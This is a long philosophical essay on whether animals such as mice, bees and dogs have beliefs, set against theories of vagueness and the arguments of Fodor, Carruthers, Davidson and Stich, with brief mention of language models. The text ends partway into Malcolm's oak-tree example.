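# Vagueness in attributing beliefs to animals and machines, and what it means for explaining the mind

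## What it means to ask whether a mouse has beliefs

In the philosophy of mind, a belief is the state of taking something to be so. Most beliefs in this sense are mundane. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* entry gives as examples that we have heads and that a coffee mug is on the desk. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether animals have beliefs too. David Hume thought no truth was more evident than that animals think and reason, while René Descartes, a century earlier, was just as sure that they do not. People now ask the same question about language models, the programs behind chatbots. Some philosophers take neither side on animals, because they think nothing settles the matter, however much anyone learns about the animal.

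A mouse in a maze has learned that there is food on the left, and it has a usual route there. When the experimenter blocks that route with a barrier, the mouse runs up to it, turns back, and reaches the food by a route it has not used before. Does the mouse believe that the food is on the left?

The example has a precedent in a real experiment. Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish (1946), in *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut*, taught 56 rats to reach a food box along a path with several right-angled turns, then blocked the path and offered a fan of new ones. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 took the one that ended four inches from where the entrance to the box had been. The rest were spread across the other eleven. This famous result has not been replicated reliably. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, reviewed 47 experiments with similar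 mazes and found that the subjects took the shortcut more often than chance in only 17% of them.

Mice do find detours, though slowly. Igata, Sasaki and Ikegaya (2016), in *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, let 14 mice learn the shortest route to food and then put a barrier across it. All 14 came to take another route consistently, but this took them between 3 and 21 days, at twenty trials a day. Xu, Girardi-Schappo and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcutting from self-motion signals reveals a cognitive map in mice*, taught mice to find food at one site and later at another, and the mice then took a shortcut between the two that they had never practised. So the mouse in the example is quicker than many real ones, but its behaviour is realistic. The puzzle about whether it has beliefs remains even when everyone agrees on what it did.

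### Attitude and content

A belief consists of an attitude, which is taking something to be true, and a content, which is what the believer takes to be true. We usually give the content with a that-clause, as in "the mouse believes that the food is on the left". The mouse could have a different attitude to the same content, such as hoping or fearing that the food is on the left. It could also believe something else, such as that the food is on the right.

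A skeptic about the mouse's beliefs could doubt either part. They may doubt that the mouse takes anything to be true, and suspect that it merely has a habit of turning left. Or they may accept that the mouse takes something to be true, but doubt that "food" and "left" capture what that is.

Tolman and colleagues faced the doubt about attitude when they tried to define "this rat expects food at location L". They thought Tolman's earlier work implied that a rat expects food at L if, when hungry and back on the path it learned, it runs down that path. They rejected this definition because opponents who held that rats learn only to make certain responses to certain stimuli could accept it too. Under their new definition, a rat expects food at L if, when it is hungry and finds the old path blocked, it runs down whichever path points straight at L. They did not claim that this definition was truer,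 since a definition, they wrote, "merely expresses a decision about how we will use words".

### Why there might be no answer

People may keep disagreeing about whether the mouse has beliefs because they don't know enough about how it found the food. Perhaps it followed a smell, in which case talk of belief looks premature. Experiments can test this. Igata and colleagues varied how often they cleaned the maze, and the mice performed no differently. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, a case like this is borderline only relative to some means of inquiry. Detectives were once stuck when a suspect had an identical twin. Then they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, which allowed them to solve some of these cases.

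Even if we knew every turn the mouse made and every cell that fired, the question could still be open, because the word "belief" might be vague. *Vagueness* (Varzi, 2003) gives the standard definition, that a word is vague when it has borderline cases. For example, "bald" clearly applies to some people and clearly does not apply to others, but our concept of baldness sets no exact number of hairs for the people in between. Counting their hairs more carefully would not settle whether they are bald, because the question itself is incomplete.

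Even if the mouse has a belief, it may be unclear which that-clause describes it. The mouse might believe that the food is on the left, that there are pellets at the end of the long corridor, or that something good to eat is over there. With people, such differences matter. Sam may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals without believing that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although these were the same man. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* entry explains how Donald Davidson uses this point to argue against animal belief. Countless descriptions would fit a dog that has seen a cat go up a tree, and no fact seems to determine which one matches how the dog thinks. This problem, called content indeterminacy, is separate from the vagueness of "belief". Even with a perfectly sharp test for which creatures have beliefs, we might be unable to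 say what the mouse believes.

Distinguishing these three matters because only ignorance calls for more laboratory work. Someone who mistakes ignorance for one of the other two may stop looking for an answer that exists. For example, a snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, but the question "Where does a snake's tail begin?" can sound as if it has no answer.

### The heap, and words with several criteria

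The standard way into vagueness is a puzzle about heaps, usually credited to the Greek philosopher Eubulides in the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two grains do not, since a single grain cannot make the difference. Carry on like this and a million grains do not make a heap, which is absurd. Written out, with H(n) for "n grains make a heap", the argument is:

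- H(1) is false.
- For every number n, if H(n) is false, then H(n + 1) is false.
- Therefore H(1,000,000) is false.

The reasoning is ordinary mathematical induction. The obvious response is to reject the middle premise. In classical logic, that means accepting that for some number n, n grains are not a heap and n + 1 grains are, which hardly anyone finds easy to believe.

To apply the sorites argument to a word, you need a series of cases ordered along a scale that determines whether the word applies, with only a tiny difference between neighbours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) entry gives height as the scale for "tall" and age for "old". It is much harder to name the scale for "belief", or to say what a mouse would need a little more of to have one.

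An adult who believes that the food is on the left goes left when she is hungry and is surprised if the food is gone. If someone asks her where it is, she answers, and if she hears that the left-hand side of the building is flooded, she concludes that the food is probably wet. These things usually occur together in adult humans, so nobody has had to decide which of them the word "belief" depends on. They don't all occur together in a mouse, which goes left and may show something like surprise but will never answer a question. How much it can infer is unknown. A language model differs from us in roughly the opposite way, since it answers questions fluently but has no hunger to act on.

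The question of whether a mouse has beliefs has the same structure as this riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? "Decapitate" could mean "remove a head" or "make headless". Removing a one-headed person's head does both, so speakers have never had to choose between the two meanings, and past usage doesn't settle whether the two-headed man has been decapitated.

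Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, reports that William Alston called this multidimensional vagueness and Arthur Burks called it combination vagueness. Égré's example is "intelligent", which leaves open which qualities count and how to add them up. *Multidimensional Vagueness* (2018) uses "healthy", which depends unequally on heart rate, body weight, blood pressure and other things. Even "heap" is somewhat multidimensional, because grains spread thinly over a football field do not make one.

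A word can be vague in both ways at once. If you add one gram at a time to a person's weight and hold everything else about their health fixed, you get the heap puzzle again. The same goes for belief, since there is no exact number of inferences a creature must be able to draw to have one. But the difference between the two kinds of vagueness matters for the mouse. A man slightly too short to be clearly tall is still nearly tall, whereas a creature that easily meets one criterion for belief and completely fails another is not obviously close to having beliefs.

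Some philosophers don't worry about exactly where belief begins. Fred Dretske held that to have beliefs is to have a rich enough set of inner systems for tracking the world, some of them acquired by learning. He thought that certain marine bacteria, which steer by tiny internal magnets, don't meet this standard. He did not say how much richer the system has to be, because he regarded that as a dispute about terminology.

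### Three theories of vagueness

Supervaluationists, among them Fine in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, treat borderline cases by considering every admissible way of making a vague word exact. Each of these is called a precisification. "At least 10,000 grains in a pile" might be one for "heap", but "at least two grains" is not, because it would turn clear non-heaps into heaps. A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. So "the mouse believes that the food is on the left" may be neither true nor false, while "either the mouse believes it or it does not" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line between believing and not believing.

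This also solves the paradox of the heap. On every precisification some grain makes the difference, so the middle premise is false. But the grain varies between precisifications, so we can't truly say of any particular grain that it makes the difference. Critics find it hard to accept that the claim "there is a cut-off" can be true when no particular cut-off makes it true.

Epistemicists, of whom Timothy Williamson is the best known, think that vague words have a cut-off that we cannot find. On their view, one particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap. The way people use the word fixes where the line falls, but nobody can survey all that use or knows how it determines the line. Close to the line, a person who gave the right verdict would be right by luck, and so would not know. Likewise, the mouse either believes or does not. We don't know where the word "believes" stops applying, and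 we cannot find out by running the mouse through mazes. The view leaves ordinary logic intact, but its defenders admit that it is very hard to believe.

Degree theorists hold that sentences can have degrees of truth between 0 and 1. Suppose that "n grains do not make a heap" is wholly true at one grain and becomes steadily less true until it is wholly false at a million. Each added grain then lowers its truth by about 0.000001. On the usual rule, "if A then B" falls short of full truth by as much as B is less true than A, so every step in the heap argument is about 0.999999 true. Each step looks faultless, but the small losses add up to a false conclusion.

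That is a neat diagnosis, but it has awkward results. If "the mouse believes that the food is on the left" is true to degree 0.6, its negation is true to degree 0.4. On the standard rule a conjunction is as true as its less true half, so "the mouse believes it and does not believe it" is also true to degree 0.4, where most of us would have called it simply false. It is also unclear what would make 0.6 the right number. And numbers put everything in a single order, which suits height but not words with several criteria. Is it truer that a mouse has beliefs, or that a language model does? There may be no saying. (Degrees of truth are also different from degrees of confidence. A mouse could be a doubtful case of a believer and still run left without hesitating.)

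The three theories differ on whether the question has an answer, but on all of them, if the mouse is a genuine borderline case, learning more about the mouse will not settle the question.

### What "determinately" means

A word applies determinately to something when the word's meaning and the facts about the thing make it right to apply the word. For supervaluationists, this means that the word applies on every precisification, or acceptable way of making its meaning precise. "The mouse does not determinately believe it" is therefore a weaker claim than "the mouse determinately does not believe it", because the first allows for a mouse that falls in between. Epistemicists deny that any mouse falls in between. They hold that it either has the belief or lacks it, even when we cannot know which.

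A question can have no determinate answer even when there are facts to know about its subject. A man who is 180 centimetres tall, for example, may be a borderline case of "tall", even though we know his exact height.

The same holds for one of the 34 rats that missed the direct path in 1946. It had run to the food box five times in training, then ran to the end of a path that led somewhere else. By the definition that Tolman and colleagues discarded, it expected food at L, provided it would still have run down the old path if that path had been open, but by the definition they adopted, it did not. If ordinary usage allows both definitions, it is indeterminate whether the rat expected food at L, even though everything it did is on record. Tolman and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that these rats had not had enough training to learn where the food was. If so, their failure shows ignorance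 and has little to do with vagueness.

Most philosophers think "determinately" is itself vague. Twilight lies between day and night, but there is no exact moment when it begins. Similarly, it may be unclear whether the mouse is a borderline case of a believer or a clear case that we have not yet learned to recognise.

### Explanation and consciousness

Much of the interest in whether mice have beliefs comes from the larger question of whether science can explain the mind. The relevant kind of explanation is reductive, meaning it shows that a higher-level fact had to hold given certain lower-level facts. For example, if you know where every grain on a barn floor lies, you can work out that there is a heap in the corner, and nothing needs to be added to the grains to make it one. For belief, the higher-level fact to be explained might be that the mouse believes the food is on the left. The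 lower-level facts might be neural, such as which cells fire and how they connect, or computational, meaning the steps by which a brain or a program processes information. Prediction alone is not enough, because a scientist could tell from a brain recording that the mouse is about to turn left without showing why a creature in that state had to have a belief.

Phenomenal consciousness is the other notion that keeps coming up. A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be it, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. There is something it is like for you to taste bread, but presumably nothing it is like to be a heap of wheat. Phenomenal consciousness is different from belief. A minute ago you believed that you have a head, but there was very likely nothing it was like to believe it, because you weren't thinking about it.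 So someone could be sure that mice feel pain but undecided about whether they have beliefs, or the other way round. Philosophers also disagree about whether consciousness has borderline cases, as belief seems to, and that disagreement affects how far a conclusion about explaining one applies to the other.

Philosophers disagree about whether there is a definite answer to whether a mouse has beliefs. Some say there is, but disagree about what it is, while others, such as Stephen Stich, think the question is moot. A further question is whether the lack of a definite answer would matter for explanation. Suppose a neuroscientist accounts for everything the mouse does, and it remains indeterminate whether the mouse believes anything. One response is that the account has left something out. Another is that it has not missed a definite fact about belief, because there isn't one. David Chalmers's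 remarks on indeterminate facts support this second response.

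## The view that the question has a definite answer

Many philosophers think that the question has a definite answer. Some are sure that mice have beliefs, and others are sure that they don't. Both groups can accept that "belief" is vague, because a vague word still has clear cases.

### Belief as an inner representation

Representational realists hold that a creature has a belief if it has an inner representation that plays the right causal role. Roughly, the representation records how things are and combines with the creature's goals to produce action. A creature could have such representations without being able to speak, and whether it has them doesn't depend on whether we find it useful to call it a believer.

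Jerry Fodor, the best-known realist, thought that these representations form a language of thought, an inner code whose symbols combine by rules, much as words combine into sentences. Andrews and Radenovic explain in *Confronting Language, Representation, and Belief* that Fodor thought animals have this inner language too and lack only an outer one.

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argue for this from a pattern in what thinkers can think. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. This would be a strange coincidence if thoughts were like entries in a phrase book, since you can learn one entry without learning any other, but you would expect it if the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn think the same goes for animals. Otherwise, some animals could learn to pick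 the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but could never learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. They accept that this is an empirical question, but bet that such animals are rare.

Even if realists are right that there is an inner code, it need not be much like a language. Andrews and Radenovic point out that maps are as flexible as sentences in this respect, since a map that can show Minneapolis north of Toronto could also show Toronto north of Minneapolis. A mouse that knows its way around a maze might well have something more like a map than a sentence. A realist could accept this, because a map with food marked on the left could still guide a hungry mouse. Andrews and Radenovic also think that Fodor needs to explain why only our species has an outer language if so many have an inner one.

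Fodor also had to say which things lack mental representations. Critics objected that if he attributed representations to animals so freely, he would have no good reason to deny them to paper clips. Silvers (1989) describes his reply in *Representational Capacity, Intentional Ascription, and the Slippery Slope*. Some creatures respond only to properties that figure in scientific laws, such as the brightness of a light. Others also respond to properties that don't, such as being a crumpled shirt, and Fodor thought that only these creatures have mental representations. He thought that paramecia, single-celled pond creatures, have none. A mouse heading for the place where it found food yesterday seems to have them, since no law mentions such places. Silvers thinks that counterexamples leave Fodor's case for this distinction inconclusive. But being unsure about paramecia is no reason to be unsure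 about mice.

### Carruthers on honey bees

Carruthers, in *On Being Simple Minded*, argues that even honey bees have beliefs. On his account, a creature must have beliefs and desires that are separate inner states, whose parts match the parts of their content, and these states must combine to produce action in ways that depend on those parts. Innate routines and trained habits don't meet this standard. Nor is it enough that we can predict a creature by treating it as if it had beliefs, because that works even for rigidly programmed behaviour.

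Carruthers first considers what information bees store. A forager that has found food returns to the dark hive and dances in a figure of eight on a vertical surface. The angle of the dance matches the angle between the food and the sun, and the number of waggles corresponds to the distance. Bees that follow the dance can then fly to a place they have never visited. Bees also keep track of where they are by adding up the direction and length of each stretch they fly, and they steer by landmarks.

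Bees also have goals, which vary independently of what they know about places. A bee may be looking for nectar, pollen, water, tree sap or a new nest site. Whether it dances about food it has found depends on how rich the food is and how far away, and it is less likely to dance when a storm is coming.

The crucial step is that the goals and the stored locations can combine freely. Carruthers gives two examples, which come to this in ordinary English:

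- The bee believes that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive and that it is now at the hive. It wants nectar. It flies 200 metres north.
- The bee believes that there is nectar 200 metres north of the hive and that it is now at the nectar. It wants to be at the hive. It flies 200 metres south.

The same record of where the nectar is sends the bee in opposite directions, depending on where it is and what it wants.

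A bee might do all this without beliefs if it had a separate mechanism for each kind of behaviour, such as scouting, returning home or dancing. Carruthers counts at least five such mechanisms and finds the idea wildly implausible, because each would have to repeat the same demanding calculations of distance and direction. This is a good argument against completely separate mechanisms, but a weaker one against several routines that use one shared navigation system. Carruthers could reply that a shared store of locations, available for different goals, is just what he means by a set of beliefs.

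A subtler alternative is that the bee never connects the location with what is there, and that tasting nectar on the dancer triggers a routine for flying wherever the dance points. Carruthers answers that bees don't dance even for rich nectar if it is too far away, and that other bees ignore dances that point too far off. So something in the bee must combine the food's distance and quality before the bee acts.

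Other scientists could not directly replicate the experiments that seemed to show that bees have mental maps, but his argument doesn't depend on bees having them. A store of learned directions and distances would be enough.

The hardest objection is that bees may fail the generality constraint, Gareth Evans's principle that a thinker who can think that a is F and that b is G must also be able to think that a is G and that b is F. A bee can represent where each of two possible nest sites lies in relation to the hive, but Carruthers doubts that any bee ever represents where one site lies in relation to the other. He replies that it doesn't follow that bees *can't* have such thoughts. Our own beliefs imply that mountains are harder to eat than rocks, but nobody thinks this until they need a philosophical example. Bees may have no use for the thought about nest sites, or may be too poor at inference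 to reach it. Aguilera Dreyse (2011) argues in *Do honeybees have concepts?* that bees fail the constraint after all. Carruthers's reply does seem stretched, because we can think the thought about mountains as soon as someone suggests it, whereas he offers no circumstances in which a bee would think about how two nest sites are related.

### Applying the argument to the mouse

The mouse at the barrier fits the argument quite well. It has stored where the food is, and it has the goal of getting food. These are separate, since a mouse that has just eaten could still know where the food is and stay where it was. When the barrier blocks its usual route, the same stored location and the same goal lead it to take a new one. If it had only a habit of running down the usual route, it would have been stuck.

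The mouse also does better than the bee on the generality constraint. In the study by Xu and colleagues, mice took an unpractised shortcut between two feeding sites, as if they could relate the two sites to each other. Carruthers doubts that bees represent this kind of relation between nest sites.

A single detour still isn't enough to show that the mouse has beliefs, because the mouse uses the stored location for only one goal. The case is stronger if the mouse would also use what it knows to avoid the left when it has reason to. Carruthers reports similar behavior in rats, which avoided a dark room in a maze after getting shocks in a different dark room. The case also depends partly on how quickly the mouse finds the way round. The mice that Igata and colleagues tested took days to settle on a new route, which is plenty of time to learn a new habit.

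Realists disagree about how much the mouse must represent to have beliefs. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues think that a creature with real beliefs and desires must represent its own actions as causing their results. Carruthers thinks this asks too much. A bird flying back to its hidden seeds need not think that flying that way will cause it to arrive, any more than you think that walking to the kitchen will cause you to have a beer. Carruthers thinks rats meet both standards, so the dispute affects insects more than rodents.

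This evidence bears on how animals work. Concluding from it that they have beliefs requires the further premise that having beliefs consists in having this sort of inner organisation, which no experiment on bees or mice tests directly. Carruthers supports the premise by pointing out that most people happily say that an ape believes a mound contains termites, and that scientists who study animals talk freely about states that carry information and guide action. This shows that his use of "belief" is natural, but not that a stricter use would be a mistake.

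### Belief as a natural kind

A realist can make a stronger case by claiming that belief is a natural kind, a category that exists whether or not anyone has a word for it. The usual example is gold. People talked about gold long before they knew that it is the element with 79 protons, and once chemists knew this, they could show that some things people had taken for gold were not gold. If belief is like this, the word refers to whatever kind of state our own beliefs belong to, and psychologists can discover which other animals have states of that kind. A definition of belief could then be wrong, whereas Tolman and his colleagues held that their own definition of what a rat expects could not be.

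Nicolas Porot defends the natural-kind view in *The Lower Bounds of Belief* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology conference (ESPP 2026). He proposes two criteria for having beliefs. An animal must have mental representations, at least some with a language-like structure, and must form, store and update them in ways similar to ours.

He thinks a vast number of species probably have beliefs. As support for language-like structure, he cites studies of logical inference in animals, including a grey parrot and chimpanzees, and tentative evidence that bees form abstract representations. To support his account of how animals update their beliefs, he cites cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to adjust their attitudes to fit what they have done. For example, people tend to value something more if they have worked hard for it, and researchers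 have observed this in numerous other species.

Porot also thinks that there is no sharp line between the species that have beliefs and those that don't. A species may have some marks of a language-like code, or some features of human belief, and lack others. He attributes the lack of a sharp line to belief being a natural kind. This makes more sense if the kind is a cluster of features that usually go together, because then no particular number of them has to be enough. Gold, by contrast, has a sharp boundary, since an atom either has 79 protons or it doesn't. Researchers might know that an animal draws logical inferences but lacks our way of revising beliefs, and still be unable to say whether it has beliefs.

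Porot's abstract does not discuss mice, but a realist who thinks mice meet both criteria can say that they definitely have beliefs and still leave other species undecided. Whether mice meet both is less certain. They clearly update what they have learned about where food is, but the evidence for a language-like code is thinner, because a mouse could find its way with a mental map. A realist who counts such maps as beliefs can more easily conclude that mice have them.

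Using human belief as the measure might seem unfair to animals whose minds work differently. Ned Block, a philosopher of mind, called this chauvinism, and Porot accepts the label. His defence is that we know this natural kind best from our own case, so we have to start there, and may have to broaden our account as we learn more about other species. This is a reasonable way to do research, but it assumes that there is a single kind to find. If the features showed no tendency to occur together across species, "belief" might be more like "weed", a useful word for things with little in common underneath.

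### Davidson's argument that animals have no beliefs

Davidson, in *Rational Animals* (1982), argues that only creatures with language have beliefs, and he thinks that only humans have language or anything enough like it. He allows for borderline cases, but he thinks the difference between having some beliefs and having none is dramatic, because having one belief requires having many others. On his view, mice clearly have no beliefs.

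Davidson grants that we explain what animals do by talking about their beliefs, and that we often have no better explanation. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's movements by supposing that it wanted to destroy a plane. They might be justified in thinking so, but they would still be wrong. Davidson concludes that we can go on talking this way about animals even if they have no beliefs.

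Davidson also argues that nothing could fix what a languageless animal believes, but he admits that this suggests only that there can't be *much* thought without language. To show that there can't be any, he needs another argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A creature that has beliefs must be capable of surprise.
2. To be surprised, it must be aware of a contrast between what it believed before and what it believes now.
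3. This awareness is a belief about a belief, so the creature must have the concept of belief.
4. A belief is something that can be true or false, so a creature with the concept of belief must have the concept of objective truth.
5. Only a creature that communicates in language can have the concept of objective truth.
6. Therefore only a creature with language has beliefs.

In Davidson's example, I believe that there is a coin in my pocket, but when I empty the pocket, I find nothing there. I would not be surprised if I merely stopped believing in the coin. To be surprised, I have to realise that I was wrong. Davidson claims that a creature must be able to think about its beliefs in order to have any, but not that it must do so whenever it has one.

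To believe something is to take it to be so, and it seems plausible that you can't take something to be so unless you have some idea that it might not be. When a missile chases a flare instead of a plane, it fails by its builders' standards but not by any standard of its own. Davidson can ask why a mouse that runs to an empty food box is any different.

One answer is that the mouse wanted food and didn't get it. *Awareness of Belief* (Butterfill, 2001) describes a pragmatist account of truth that would support this answer. On this account, a belief is true when the condition needed for actions based on it to succeed is met. If the food is gone, the mouse's belief is false because running left won't get the mouse what it wants. The mouse can be mistaken in this sense without having any idea of what a mistake is. Davidson would probably say that this only describes failure from the outside,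 but being right still matters to the mouse because it affects whether the mouse gets food.

### Does surprise require a belief about one's belief?

Animals react when things turn out differently from what they have learned to expect. Andrews and Radenovic describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys watched someone put two eggplants behind a screen, one after the other. When the screen went up, the monkeys looked longer if there was only one eggplant than if there were two. It would be natural to call them surprised.

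Surprise doesn't seem to require any thoughts about beliefs. A monkey could represent two eggplants, see only one, and look longer because what it sees doesn't match. The comparison is between two representations of eggplants, and neither is about the monkey's own mind. Likewise, a mouse that finds a box empty could compare "food here" with "no food here" and start searching. People may be surprised in this way too. If you reach for a light switch that isn't there, your first thought is probably about the wall rather than about your own belief.

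Davidson would say that the monkeys are merely startled, and that real surprise includes knowing that you were wrong. He can use the word that way, but then it is no longer clear why every believer must be capable of surprise. His reason is that if I believe there is a coin in my pocket, something might happen that would change my mind. But a creature can drop one belief and gain another without noticing that it has done so, and Davidson himself says that surprise requires this further step. The argument therefore seems to work only if surprise is simple enough that every believer is capable of it, but complex enough to involve a belief about a belief. He also claims that no creature could have a general stock of beliefs without being open to surprises of the complex sort. But this is very close to what he set out to prove, and the coin example doesn't establish it.

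### Does the concept of belief require language?

Even if Davidson is right about surprise, he still has to show that a creature without language could not have the concept of belief. Understanding what someone says involves thinking about the same things as they do, even when you disagree, which gives you the idea of a world independent of what either of you thinks. That explains how language could be one way to get the concept of truth, but Davidson needs it to be the only way, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

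Davidson instead offers an analogy. Someone bolted to one spot could tell in which direction many objects lay but not how far away they were. To find an object's distance, they would need to sight it from two places. Davidson thinks that two creatures who talk about the same object give each other the second vantage point, and that the idea of an objective world comes from this. But a single creature that is free to move can sight an object from two places by itself, and the analogy doesn't explain why it couldn't do something similar with evidence, by checking what it smelled against what it now sees.

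Butterfill raises a different problem. He thinks there are two ways of being aware of beliefs. Some creatures might keep track of who believes what, and know how each believer will act, without understanding that beliefs can be false. He compares them to someone who can use a map to get around Bielefeld, and can tell a good map from a bad one, but doesn't know that maps work because they represent the city. Other creatures understand why a belief gives someone a reason to act, and only they need the concept of truth. If Butterfill is right, a creature could be aware that its beliefs had changed without having the concept of objective truth, so Davidson's argument would fail before the step about language.

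Chimpanzees may be a more direct counterexample. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The animals kept their initial view when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and changed it when the evidence against it was stronger. The researchers conclude that chimpanzees reflect on their evidence metacognitively, meaning that they think about their own thinking. If so, it is hard to see why they would need language to have the concept of belief. A skeptic could reply that the chimpanzees were thinking only about boxes and noises, not about their own minds. That may be right, but then they revised their views sensibly without the concept of belief, and Davidson would have to explain why those views were not beliefs.

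Davidson gives a reason to think that language makes a large difference to what a creature can believe, but no convincing reason to think that creatures without language believe nothing.

### What would prove each side wrong

Carruthers is fairly clear about what evidence would count against his view. The *Sphex* wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow and leaves it there while she goes in, as if to check for intruders. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and goes in to check again, and she can repeat this indefinitely. If all insect behaviour were this rigid, Carruthers says, there would be no reason to think that insects have minds. By the same reasoning, he should drop his claim about the mouse if its detours all came from innate routines or trained habits.

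Fodor and Pylyshyn would lose their bet if animals were commonly able to learn that the square is larger than the triangle but not that the triangle is larger than the square. Mice could also fail Porot's criteria, for example if they stored and updated information in ways quite unlike ours.

It is harder to say what would refute Davidson, though he concedes that his reasoning is open to challenge at several points. He discusses the philosopher Donald Weiss's imaginary example of Arthur, a "superdog" from another planet who grows up alone and without language. Arthur fails to hammer a piece of metal into shape, paces about, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Davidson agrees that if Arthur is really surprised, then he has beliefs and has reflected on them, even without language. But he thinks Weiss's description begs the question, and the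 only evidence of the right kind that he offers is communication in language. By that standard, nothing a mouse does in a maze could show that it believes the food is on the left.

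## The view that nothing fixes what an animal believes

Davidson is sure that mice have no beliefs, and Carruthers is sure that even bees have some. Stich (1979), in *Do Animals Have Beliefs?*, argues that both are wrong because the question has no answer, and that the reason is our concept of belief rather than our ignorance about animals. To show this, he makes the best case he can for each side.

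### Stich's case for animal beliefs

A man sees his wife put beer in the refrigerator. Hours later, while eating potato chips, he says he'd like a beer, goes to the refrigerator and takes one. His behavior is very hard to explain without saying that he wanted a beer and believed there was some there.

Stich thinks such explanations rest on a rough everyday theory about two kinds of inner state, beliefs and desires. On this theory, hunger and thirst produce desires. Perception produces beliefs, which combine to produce more beliefs. Beliefs and desires together produce further desires, down to simple ones such as wanting to move a leg, which cause movements. A state counts as a belief because of how it interacts with all the other states.

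The theory seems to fit a dog about as well as it fits the man. Fido scratches at the door because he wants a bone, and he believes that his master will open the door if he scratches and that he can reach the bone if the door is open. Stich grants that psychologists might one day explain what dogs do without mentioning anything like beliefs and desires. But people and dogs are related and behave in similar ways, so he would be astonished if such a theory worked for dogs and could not be adapted to people. By this argument, if people have beliefs, so do dogs. Stich makes the argument for "higher animals" and does not say whether they include mice.

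### Stich's case against animal beliefs

Fido has watched his master bury a meaty bone in the yard, and he is pawing at the spot. We would naturally say he believes that there is a meaty bone buried in the yard, but it is unclear whether he has the concept of a bone. He knows nothing about where bones come from or what they do in a body. He would take no interest in the tiny bones of the middle ear or the collarbone of a blue whale. He could not tell a real bone from a plastic one coated in flavoured soy protein, and nobody could explain the difference to him. Stich says we would not credit a person this ignorant about bones with beliefs about them. The same goes for meat, yards and burying. So we can't say what Fido believes, and it seems absurd to explain his behaviour by beliefs we can't specify.

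It isn't obvious that the concept of a bone requires so much. A two-year-old who says that the dog has a bone may know nothing about skeletons either, and most of us would say that she believes the dog has a bone. Stich could reply that if her parents tell her the plastic bone isn't real, she will eventually understand, whereas Fido never will. But this difference concerns what she will understand later, and it is unclear why it should settle what she believes now.

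The mouse knows nothing about nutrition, and it would presumably be just as keen on a tasty pellet with no food value. So if Fido has no beliefs about bones, the mouse seems to have none about food.

### Why more research would not help

The philosopher David Armstrong thought the problem was only our ignorance of what animals believe. In his view, when we say a dog believes that its master is at the door, we mean that the dog has some idea of its own that picks out its master, another that picks out the door, and another that applies in roughly the cases where we would say "at". We don't claim to say exactly what these ideas are, and finding out might take "generations of work by animal psychologists".

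Stich first objects that nothing in English works like this. We can sometimes swap one name for another when we report a belief, but Armstrong also needs to swap any two descriptions that happen to be true of the same things. Suppose the people who will audit Jones's class are exactly the people who have seen a giant panda born in captivity. Jones believes that the department chairman will audit his class. It doesn't follow, on any reading, that Jones believes the chairman has seen a panda born. Stich admits that this objection is superficial, because Armstrong could invent a new verb that allows such swaps.

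His more serious objection is that the research would not produce what Armstrong wants. Suppose psychologists study Fido for years and compile a complete list of the shapes, textures, flavours and smells that make him react as he does to bones. An object that fits the list is lying in front of him, and he tenses with anticipation. We still can't say he believes there is a bone in front of him, for the reasons already given. Nor can we say he believes there is an object with a certain geometry and certain organic molecules on its surface, because he would have to know some chemistry to believe that.

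Stich's explanation is that we can say what someone believes only if they share much of our network of beliefs on the subject. Fido does not, so studying him further will not let us say what he believes.

This is a good argument that no English sentence exactly fits Fido's state, however much we learn. But his state could still have definite content that English can't express, as several of Stich's critics argue.

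### Why Stich thinks the question has no answer

Fido's states behave like beliefs but have no content that we can state. Are they beliefs? Stich thinks either answer is uncomfortable.

If they are, some beliefs have no obvious truth value. The belief that there is beer in the refrigerator is true if there is beer in the refrigerator, but we can't give such a condition for a belief whose content we can't state. It also becomes hard to call Fido's reasoning good or bad, since good reasoning generally leads from truths to truths.

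If states whose content we cannot specify are not beliefs, then animals have no beliefs, but neither do people whose outlook is different enough from ours. A scientist in the distant future who explained an accepted theory to students might not be expressing any belief, merely because we could not understand the theory. Whether a state was a belief would depend on how much its owner resembled us. Stich thinks a science of behaviour has no use for such a distinction, and he later developed this point into a case against using belief in science at all.

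Stich concludes that our ordinary concept of belief does not settle whether animals have beliefs. In the people we usually deal with, states that work like beliefs also have contents we can state, so we have never had to decide whether a state without such a content could be a belief. Fido's states clearly work like beliefs but clearly lack a content we can state, and past usage doesn't tell us whether a belief must have one. The case resembles the riddle about decapitating a two-headed man. Stich ends with his young son's answer to whether animals have beliefs: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." His own argument, though, is that a condition for belief is unsettled, not that Fido has beliefs to some degree.

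Starzak and Newen, in *How to ascribe beliefs to animals* (2020), interpret Stich as saying that animals might have beliefs, but we could never be justified in saying so. This fits much of what he says about Fido's bone, but he concludes that there is no answer, not that there is one we can't discover.

### Malcolm's dog at the oak tree

The philosopher Norman Malcolm told a story to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing a cat, which heads for an oak but turns aside just before reaching it and climbs a maple instead. The dog misses the turn, stands up against the trunk of the oak and barks at its branches. Malcolm thought anyone watching would say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

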